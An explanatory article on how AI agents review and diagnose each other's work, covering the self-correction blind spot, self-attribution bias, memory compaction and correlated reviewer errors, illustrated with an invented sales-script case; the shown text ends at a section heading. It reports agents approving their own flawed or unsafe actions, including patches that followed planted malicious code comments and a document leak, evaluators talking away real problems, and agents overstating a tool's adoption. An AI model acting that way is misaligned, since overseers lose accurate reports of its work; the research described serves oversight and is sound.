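# Diagnosis and peer review among AI agents

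## What it means for one AI agent to check another

Peer review among AI agents means that one agent examines another's work before anyone relies on it. Diagnosis is the related task of finding which step or agent caused a wrong result. Both have become more important since 2025, as developers moved from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that work for hours and pass tasks to each other.

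An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works towards a goal over many steps. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an action that the surrounding software carries out when the model requests it, such as running code, opening a file or sending a message. The software returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next request. This repeats until the loop reaches a stopping condition.

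A session is one continuous run of that loop. During a session, the model can see everything it has read and written so far, which Willison counts as the agent's short-term memory. A new session starts without this record, so developers often give agents a memory file, where they can leave notes in text for later sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context window (the text that the model can see at once) and loads into it instructions from the user and up to 200 lines of the agent's own notes.

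Notes leave out some of what happened, which matters when they are used for checking. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and pursue common goals. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to put into its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. Kozobarich found that entries such as "I verified before reporting" can stay in memory after the doubts recorded with them are gone. An agent can go back to its action log within a session, but after several rounds of summary only the conclusion is left, and the agent takes it as given in the next session.

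### The sales script

This section and later ones use a made-up example. A company asks an agent for a script that totals sales by month. The data file holds 1,000 sales records for one quarter, worth $500,000 in all. In 40 of them, worth $30,000, the date is blank because a shop till failed to record it. The company wants every sale counted, but nobody has mentioned blank dates to the agent.

The agent, called the author agent from here on because the others will check its work, writes a script that adds up the records by month. The script leaves out the 40 undated records without showing an error message. The author agent then writes tests using six invented sales, each with a date. The monthly totals come out right because the tests, like the script, assume that every sale has a date. The author agent writes in its memory file: "Monthly sales script verified, all tests pass." It hands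 over monthly totals that add up to $470,000.

The fault is ordinary. In pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables, grouping leaves out rows with a blank group label unless the programmer asks otherwise. The pandas user guide, *Group by*, documents this default. Moffitt, in *Pandas Groupby Warning*, shows the effect on a table of 20 customers with $8,000,000 in sales. Grouping by region gives the correct total, but grouping by region and customer segment gives $7,019,000 because four customers have no segment. The printed table still looks normal. Moffitt already knew about this default and had recently made the mistake again.

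### Detecting, locating and repairing a fault

Detecting a fault means establishing that something is wrong. Locating it means identifying the cause, which may be a line of code, a step or, in a team, one agent. Repairing it means changing the work to remove the fault without introducing a new one. A team of agents can divide these tasks among its members. A critic only looks for faults. A researcher gathers evidence about a suspected fault, for example by running code or reading logs, and so can confirm it and trace its source. A maintainer decides what to do about a reported fault and carries out the repair. "Reviewer" means any agent that checks work.

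Suppose a critic has the sales script and its tests but can only read them. A good critic will point out that the grouping step has no instruction for blank dates and that all six test records have a date. This is only a suspicion, because the critic cannot tell whether the real file contains any blank dates. It may well list this point alongside several others that turn out not to be problems.

A researcher can find out by comparing the input with the output. It counts 1,000 records going in and 960 coming out, and sees that the total has fallen from $500,000 to $470,000. It then looks up the 40 missing records and finds that none of them has a date, which establishes both the fault and its cause. Comparing totals also exposed the missing $981,000 in Moffitt's table, and it doesn't require understanding the code.

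The maintainer could stop the silent loss in several ways. It could set `dropna=False` so that pandas keeps blank labels and the report gains a line for undated sales. It could also recover the dates from another record, or leave the 40 records out and print a warning with their number. Moffitt advises deciding consciously whether such rows belong in the result, and for that the maintainer needs to know what the company asked for. It should also add a test with a blank date and delete "verified" from the memory file so that the next session doesn't read it.

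What a reviewer can find depends heavily on the information it is given. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) put faults into 47 software design documents and paired each with a scripted conversation in which a developer and an agent had settled the design. In one case they had agreed on a time limit of 60 seconds, but the document gave five minutes. A reviewer that received the conversation, framed as its own earlier exchange, caught such conflicts in 416 of 423 chances. The same model caught one when given the document alone. The selection of conflicts explains part of this gap, because Farrag had excluded any that test readers could spot from the document. Decisions missing from the document allow a fairer comparison because they were not filtered this way. The reviewer detected 94.8% of these omissions with the conversation and 62.4% without it. The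 conversation made almost no difference for faults visible in the document itself.

The sales script is a small example of the same problem. If the company had told the author agent that undated records were cancelled orders, dropping them would have been correct, and a critic that saw only the script could not have known that.

Fresh-session review means review by the same model in a new session that does not contain the author's conversation. But a new Claude Code session in the same project loads the notes saved in its memory files, and if those notes include "verified", the reviewer starts from the author's conclusion. A subagent, which is a helper that a session launches for a particular job, does not receive those notes unless it is a fork, which inherits the whole conversation.

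Finding more faults also doesn't guarantee better final work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a setup in which one model produces answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects them, and the first model revises. When the same model acted as reviewer, it flagged the largest share of errors, but accuracy did not rise significantly. It also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and only 15% of its rejections led to a repair. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors, but 43% of its rejections led to a repair, and accuracy did rise.

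### Scoring a reviewer

To score a reviewer, an experimenter has to know which errors the work contains. A common solution is to plant errors in the work, keep a list of them, and compare the reviewer's reports with the list.

Say a document contains 10 planted errors. The reviewer files 8 reports, and 4 of them describe planted errors. Its recall, the share of the real faults that it found, is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real faults, is 4 out of 8, or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

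F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer cannot score well by flagging everything. A reviewer that filed 100 reports and caught all 10 errors would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F1 of about 18%. The ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 55%.

Real scores can be lower than newcomers expect. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), five in each. Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing in a fresh session with only the finished piece in view, filed 4.5 reports per piece on average, and 1.4 of them were right. That comes to a recall of 27.1%, a precision of 31.5% and an F1 of 28.6%. (Song works out F1 for each piece and then averages, which is why the last figure is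 not quite the harmonic mean of the other two.)

Such numbers also depend on how reports are matched to planted errors. Song used a scoring function that compared line numbers and shared words. Farrag tried string matching in a pilot, found that its mistakes varied with the type of review, and used three language models as judges instead. To check the judges, Farrag mixed in sham defects, which were descriptions of faults that nobody had planted. With the final instructions, the judges wrongly credited reviewers with finding 26 of the 2,256 sham defects.

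Precision also has a weakness, because real work contains faults that nobody planted. Farrag's reviewer without the conversation averaged 23 findings per document, and more than 18 of them matched no planted error. Farrag does not count these as false, since some may point to genuine problems. Recall on planted errors is easier to trust, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An experimenter who assumed that every sale has a date would never have planted the fault in the sales script.

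### Why people disagree about it

Agent review borrows from older human practices in which someone who didn't do the work checks it, such as code review, journal refereeing and outside audits. Human review has a mixed record. Farrag cites experiments from the 1990s in which inspectors who worked from assigned scenarios found more faults than those who used checklists, and in which group meetings could lose findings that individuals had brought to them. Agent review also differs from human review because the reviewer is often another session of the same model and, as Willison stresses, an agent cannot take responsibility for a verdict as a person can.

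Advocates point out that a single agent checks its work against the assumptions that produced it. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) argue that self-review "shares the blind spots of the original reasoning" and liken it to accountants certifying their own books. In their data-analysis system at the company Isotopes AI, the agent that writes the code cannot declare it finished. A critic judges the result against criteria fixed before the work began and can veto it.

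An engineer at Anthropic reports a similar experience with long-running coding agents. Agents asked to grade their own output praised it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre, and making a separate evaluator sceptical proved far easier than making the author agent self-critical. In one comparison, an agent working alone built a game maker, but the game in it ignored the player's input. A team that included an evaluator, which clicked through the running program, produced a game that worked. However, the comparison covered only one request, and the team also had a planning agent and cost more than 20 times as much, so it does not show how much the evaluator contributed.

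Sceptics have two main worries. The first is correlated errors, which two models share more often than chance and their separate error rates would predict. Take two reviewers that each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given fault 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same faults, that figure is 30%, and the second reviewer adds expense without catching anything more. A copy of the model that wrote the sales script might assume complete dates just as readily as the author agent did. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues accept this concern. They rely on the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect layers stop a hazard provided that their holes do not line up, and they use cross-model review, running writers and critics on different providers' models. The Anthropic engineer also concedes that the evaluator is still a language model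 that tends to judge language models' output leniently, and that early versions found real problems but then approved the work anyway after reasoning them away.

The other worry is that teams fail in ways a lone agent would not. Kozobarich describes how agents in the AI Village come to treat agreement as evidence in itself, and cites an experiment in which two agents rightly refused a suspicious request for a bad reason. Both had relied on the same identity signal, which an attacker could have compromised, and each treated the other's agreement as extra confirmation. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* covers a Google DeepMind preprint which suggests that a team often does worse than one agent working alone. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, complains in the same article that agents in groups are "too agreeable" and seek a compromise even when one of them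 is the known expert. Yet Zou includes a critic agent in his own research teams to find the other agents' mistakes.

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that outside checks can be useful and that the choice of reviewer matters. They disagree about how independent one language model can be of another, and about whether the faults a reviewer catches outweigh those the team introduces. The first disagreement matters less when the reviewer can run a test, because the sales script returns 960 records whichever model counts them. But an agent still has to think of counting them, and one that shares the author's assumption may not.

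## Why an agent misses its own faults

The author agent finished the sales script without noticing that 40 records had gone missing. It could have missed them for any of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

An agent may miss a fault it knows how to spot because the work appears in its own earlier turn rather than in a user's request. For example, an agent might write a script in which pandas drops rows with a blank date, then move on to the next task without noticing. If a user pasted the same script into a new chat, the model might point out the problem at once.

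The agent may also lack the knowledge needed to recognize the fault. A model that never learned how pandas treats blank labels will not find the fault by rereading the code. Knowledge of the task matters just as much, since an agent that assumed undated sales were cancelled orders would see nothing wrong with leaving them out.

An agent may also miss a fault because it never looked at the evidence. It could know pandas well and still miss 40 blank dates in a file because it never compared the input records with the output records.

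In principle, any outside agent removes the framing, because it reads the script as somebody else's text. Another session of the same model is enough for that, although this doesn't establish that reviews improve in practice. Missing knowledge is harder to supply, because a second copy of the model has learned the same things. The knowledge must come from a different model, from documentation or from a person who knows what the company wants. If evidence is missing, someone has to look for it, for example by counting the records. An outside agent that only reads the script is no better placed than the author agent, which could do the count itself if something prompted it to.

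### The same error in two places

A language model receives a chat as one long text, with markers showing whose turn is whose. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same mistake in either the user's turn or the model's. In the external condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the internal condition, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's turn for the model to continue. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the error when it is in the user's message, but ends its turn without mentioning the error when it is in its own.

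The comparison separates framing from knowledge. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently knows enough to correct it. If it leaves the same error alone in its own turn, ignorance can't be the reason. Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as follows:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

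Accuracy is the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. A score of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. If a model cannot correct external errors either, Tsui sets the score to 0. On a set of trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%.

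Tsui used three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial items, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 school maths problems, each with a solution to which GPT-4.1 had added a mistake. The third has 448 harder maths solutions containing mistakes that language models had actually made. Across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5% but varied widely. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. Four of the models also had an average blind spot of 62.8% on tests of logic and of tracking shuffled objects, so the effect isn't limited to maths.

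Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower it from 64.5% to about 7%. On the school maths problems, average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% that the models reached when the error came from the user. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy to about 60%.

Adding the word "Wait" can largely correct faults of this kind without the expense of a second agent. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The word also can't supply information the model doesn't know or hasn't seen. In the sales example, it might remind the author agent what pandas does with blank labels, but the agent would still have to open the file to find out whether there are any. A better prompt would tell the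 agent to compare the number and total value of the records before and after grouping.

### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Developers teach a model to hold a conversation by fine-tuning it, or training it further on example answers. People who write or rate these answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several collections of examples. In the ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170.

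To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to maths, while all the test questions were mathematical or trivial, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical knowledge.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some scores were slightly negative. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.6% of the school maths problems when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, so this training does not always remove it. Qwen3-32B averaged 89.4% accuracy on internal errors with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. Adding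 "Wait" with reasoning off raised the figure to 79.3%. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to an agent that reasons at length before it acts.

In two small models, Tsui also measured the average difference in internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) between the internal and external conditions, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. On school maths, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. This is good evidence that the turn marker itself suppresses correction, but it explains only part of the effect, because the same model reached 65.2% when the error came from the user. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

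*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a more ambitious explanation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper treats the model's internal state at each step as a function of the previous state, and an error as a small disturbance to that state. For each step, a matrix describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Petrova and Vejsiu multiply these matrices together and compute the product's spectral radius, ρ, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying the product repeatedly makes the disturbance eventually die away. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is 1 or more, because the error then never fades and the model continues as though the error were correct. They argue that an error in the user's message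 is not subject to this because it enters as fixed input.

On this account a word such as "Wait" works by adding a disturbance of its own. If κ is the size of that disturbance relative to the internal state, the word should trigger correction when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

This is best read as a proposal, because its account of the blind spot is inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu place the blind spot where ρ is 1 or more, but they concede that the threshold is vacuous there. To explain why "Wait" works, they set ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026, and they estimate κ for the word at 0.243. But under their theorem there is no blind spot at that value of ρ for the word to remove. Their measurements are also hard to reconcile, because they report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models without any correction method, yet the rates they list for those models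 average about 36%. Tsui's evidence about training doesn't depend on their theorem or their measurements.

### Errors that models make by themselves

Nearly all of these figures come from errors that experimenters deliberately put into the model's turn, so that they could choose errors the model can correct. The 64.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents overlook their own mistakes at work.

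Tsui ran a smaller test on mistakes that three small models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes into the user's message, the models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. At least that share of the errors was within the model's ability to fix. The rest are ambiguous, but in most of those cases the model probably didn't know better. Small models on hard maths may be an unfavourable case, but the result is a reason to doubt that a copy of the same model would catch most of what the author agent missed, because using a copy only stops the mistake from being presented as the model's own.

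### Asking an agent to judge its own work

In Tsui's internal condition, nobody asked the model to check anything. Many real systems include such a request, as when a developer asks a coding agent whether the change it just wrote is correct or safe to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge an action more leniently when the action appears as its own earlier turn.

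Khullar and colleagues use four datasets in their main experiments. In the first, a model writes a patch (a proposed change to code) for a real software issue and rates its correctness, and the project's tests then show whether the patch works. In the second, the code contains planted comments, written to look like notes from the maintainers, with instructions to do something unsafe. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed such a comment, then asked it to rate their risk and say whether to approve them. The third consists of 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, a model handles a company's email under threat of replacement and can leak confidential documents.

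The researchers compared three ways of asking a model to rate an action. In the baseline, the action appears in a user's message in a new context. In the previous-turn format, it appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

On code correctness, a statistic called AUROC measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It dropped mainly because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction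 when the patch appeared as its own work. Some individual verdicts flipped. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Flips in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Believing that it wrote a piece of work seems to have little effect on how leniently a model judges it. Khullar and colleagues presented the patch in a new context and varied only the stated author. Whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody, a model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. An instruction such as "pretend that someone else wrote this" is therefore unlikely to help much if the work stays in the agent's own turn.

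The bias was strongest when the model was rating something it had actually just produced, and it often vanished when another model's code was in the same place. Tsui found a large effect even with errors the models had not written, but the two experiments measured different things. Tsui recorded whether a model corrects an error unasked, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict every time. An explicit request may have much the same effect as "Wait", leaving only a leniency towards the model's own output. If so, a prompt is a good remedy for an agent that never stops to check, but a weaker one for an agent that checks and then approves.

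Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code and found no consistent change in the bias. Reasoning models' good scores on Tsui's maths problems therefore do not show that these models can review their own code fairly.

The practical remedy is to copy the action, along with the transcript that led to it, into a new context and ask there. Without the transcript, the reviewer may miss earlier decisions, as Farrag's did. Developers often ask a follow-up question in the same session instead, because that is easier to build and cheaper to run. They may also never see the harm, since a developer who tested a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' patches would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 in every format. The size of the bias in long working sessions is still unknown, because Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not study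 sessions that software had condensed partway through.

### When outside feedback helps

Well before these experiments, some researchers had reported that language models improve their answers when asked to criticise and revise them, while others had found no gain or even a loss. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the work up to May 2024 and attributed much of the disagreement to tests that made self-correction look more effective than it was. One method used the known right answers to decide when to stop revising, so it could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Another started from first drafts written with poor instructions or wrong examples, which left plenty of room for improvement.

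With such cases set aside, the survey found no major study in which prompting alone led models to correct themselves reliably on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code or a web search. Because models could usually revise an answer once they had sound feedback, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was producing that feedback.

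The survey mostly predates reasoning models, so its negative conclusion about prompting is partly out of date. It conflicts less than it seems to with the success of "Wait", because Tsui's main experiments used errors that the models could mostly correct and included no right answers that they could change to wrong ones. The surveyed studies dealt with models' own errors, many of which the models may not have known how to fix. Tsui's result of 4.3% to 10.8% on such errors fits the survey's conclusion quite well.

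The point about evidence has held up. When a program crashes, the agent learns something it would not have learned by rereading the code, whoever wrote it. But how useful that feedback is depends on what the tests check. The author agent ran its code, and all six tests passed. A second agent that reran them would see the same result.

### How a doubt becomes a fact in memory

An agent can also lose track of its doubts when the software condenses a long record into a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose the author agent had noted, "Six tests pass, real file not checked yet." If the summary shortens this to "Sales script verified," it omits the only part that would have prompted a later session to check the real file.

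*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) documents this kind of rewriting in real memory products. A tentative entry, for example that a user noted Alice's promotion, becomes a plain statement that she was promoted. Agents then acted on how confident the entry sounded and largely ignored its source. Summaries can also contain guesses by the model that wrote them, and *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that an agent reading a summary can't tell these guesses from facts its tools established. In 29 of the 35 failed runs analysed there, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary.

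A false entry in an agent's memory tends to stay there. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distortions in an agent's memory, which raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions remained, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

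An agent can also copy an error into new memories. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes old errors that affect what an agent does from those it then writes into new memories. Kozobarich found an example of the second kind in the AI Village. Agents there had built a benefits checker, which the charity Heifer International rejected in a polite, probably automated reply. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

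*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the process under controlled conditions. At each step, an agent reads its memory, acts, and condenses the result into its next memory. With a Llama model, one planted error led to an average of 0.7 wrong later steps in the shortest chains and 7.3 out of 8 in the longest. A correction at the end helped little. Identical chains without a planted error produced no wrong steps, so repetition alone did not cause the errors. The agent could not catch the planted error because its condensed memory no longer held the source it needed to check the figure.

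Deleting a suspect entry repairs only part of the damage. In *StateWise* (2026), a single wrong record could make an agent fail or act unsafely. Removing the record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed, whereas replacing it with verified evidence brought the agent to about 93% on both measures of success. In the sales example, the maintainer should therefore replace "verified" in the memory file with a more useful note: "Tests cover six dated sales only. The real file has 40 undated sales worth $30,000, and the company wants them counted."

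## What a fresh session or a different model adds

A developer can get a second check on an agent's work by opening a new session of the same model or using a different model. A new session should reduce self-attribution bias, and a different model may also supply missing knowledge. But a second check is only worthwhile if it catches faults the first one missed, and two capable reviewers can easily miss the same faults.

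### When two checkers miss the same fault

Multiplying two miss rates, as in 30% × 30% = 9%, assumes that the faults one checker tends to miss are no harder than average for the other. Real faults vary in difficulty, so the assumption is often false.

Take one particular fault and two checkers that work in separate sessions. If one misses it with probability m1 and the other with probability m2, both miss it with probability m1 × m2. For a fault picked at random, the chance is the average of this product over all the faults. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

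P(both miss) = m1 · m2 + Cov(m1, m2).

In the product on the right, m1 and m2 are the two checkers' average miss rates. The covariance compares their miss rates fault by fault. It is positive when faults that are hard for one checker are also hard for the other.

Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and each of two checkers misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each checker then misses 50% of faults. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss 25% of faults. But both miss an easy fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and a hard one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), an average of 41%. The 16-percentage-point difference is the covariance of their misses. Adding the second checker lowers the share of missed faults from 50% to 41%, and a third one like it would lower the share only to 36.5%.

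Two sessions of the same model with the same instructions have the same miss rate for every fault. The covariance of their miss rates across faults is therefore a variance, which can't be negative, so repeated reviews by one model can do no better on average than independent reviews. A different checker can do better. Suppose each checker misses 10% of its easy faults and 90% of its hard ones, and the faults that are easy for one are hard for the other. Both would then miss any given fault only 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9), although each would still miss half the faults when working alone.

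Engineers worked this out for N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system compares the outputs. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs written separately can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, which can fail together less often than independence predicts.

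A different method can matter as much as a different model. Suppose a reviewer that only reads the sales script fails 90% of the time to notice that grouping drops records with blank dates, whichever model it runs on. Another reviewer compares the number and value of the records before and after grouping, and misses the loss 5% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 4.5% of the time. Comparing totals wouldn't reveal a sale counted in the wrong month, since the total stays the same, but a reviewer reading the code might notice it.

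### Ten kinds of review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared fresh sessions and different models on the 30 pieces of work from the earlier fresh-session experiment. Each piece has five planted errors: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in its real setting, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one piece had a function for counting business days that treated Saturdays as working days. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces and, in separate sessions, planted the errors.

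Song ran each of ten conditions three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. In four conditions Claude reviewed its own work, and in the other six the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some reviewers saw only the finished work, while others also saw the request that led to it. Song excluded 30 sessions with doubtful records and 14 failed calls. The table gives the results for the remaining 856 sessions, in percent.

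| Reviewer | What it could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Claude, same session | Conversation and work | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
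| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | Request and work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, second review in the same session | Conversation, first review and work | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only repeated review in the same session differed significantly from review in a fresh session given only the work. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead of about 4 points over the fresh Claude session could be due to chance. Song didn't test for equivalence, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally good either.

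### The small gain from a fresh session

The fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the session that had produced the work, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). Its recall of the planted errors was about a point lower. Its F1 was higher because it filed fewer reports that matched no planted error, 3.1 per piece compared with 4.2.

The first version of Song's fresh-session paper made a much stronger claim, that this kind of review beat every form of self-review tested, based on the first of three runs. In that run, fresh-session review had an F1 of 37.2% and same-session review 25.7%. In the second run, same-session review scored higher, with 28.6% against 25.0%. An audit then found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that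 a model had produced them and excluded the run. Averaged over the runs, the fresh session's advantage is significant only if the excluded run's 30 records are included.

In the corrected version, Song still maintains that a second review works better in a fresh session than in the same one (28.6% against 21.7%). One weakness of this comparison is that the prompt for the same-session review told the model to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction would leave out errors it had already reported, and would lose credit for them if Song scored the second list by itself. The two kinds of review also scored nearly the same in the third run.

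Khullar and colleagues' findings on self-attribution bias might have led one to expect a larger gain. Song's set-up explains much of the difference. The same-session reviewer was not judging text in its own turn, because the review prompt pasted the work into a user's message. It was also looking at errors that other sessions had planted, whereas the bias is strongest towards work that a model has just produced. Song's same-session reviewer therefore already had much of what a fresh session is supposed to provide. (The prompts come from the experiment's script, as Song did not record what each session actually received.)

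The tasks also differed. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating or an approval, which leaves room for leniency. Song told every reviewer to look for errors under five headings and give the location of each. An agent that would approve its own code as safe to merge may still list the code's faults when asked to.

Language differences could have hidden part of a real gain from fresh sessions. The work and the descriptions of the planted errors are in Korean, and the scoring program looks for words that a review shares with those descriptions. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. Some fresh sessions may have described errors correctly in English and received no credit.

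There is also evidence that a new session doesn't change what the model can notice. Song measured overlap as the number of planted errors both reviews found, divided by the number at least one found. The overlap was 52.2% between two fresh Claude sessions and 59.9% between a fresh session and a same-session review, so the fresh and same-session reviews found much the same errors. If the conversation had kept the model from noticing a particular kind of error, the second overlap should have been lower than the first.

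A fresh session reviewed the draft of Song's own manuscript and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. A later session checked the references and found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries, which earlier reviews had missed. The first version still credited Tsui with two figures on how the blind spot grows with task complexity, neither of which appears in Tsui's paper. Even a reviewer in a fresh session has to open the cited paper to catch that error.

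### Pairing two models

Song's main test of a different model counted the planted errors that two reviews found between them. In the first run, a fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 each saw only the work. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points is significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

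The covariance formula shows how far these two models were from independent. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 35.9%. Both models missed the same 65 errors, or 43.3%, which makes the covariance 7.4 percentage points. Some of this must come from errors that are hard for any reviewer. Over all runs, fresh Claude sessions found 48% of the wrong facts but only 13% of the errors about the work's real setting. GPT-5.4, with the request in view, also found more of the wrong facts (58%) than of the setting errors (26%). A positive covariance therefore doesn't by itself show that two models share a defect in their training.

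It's less clear that the gain came from using two different models. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude sessions found together, so it may just have been the better reviewer. Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces for which every session had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). On this evidence, a team that can call GPT-5.4 twice has no firm reason to replace one call with Claude.

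The overlap in errors found gives some evidence that different models tend to catch different errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46.1% of the errors that either found, whereas two sessions of the same model in the same condition shared between 52% and 62%. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash shared only 36.5%, but Flash found fewer errors overall, which itself tends to lower the overlap. Adding a Gemini 2.5 Pro review to the mixed pair raised coverage only from 56.7% to 58.0%, so larger panels of reviewers may add little.

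### Code, documents and weaker reviewers

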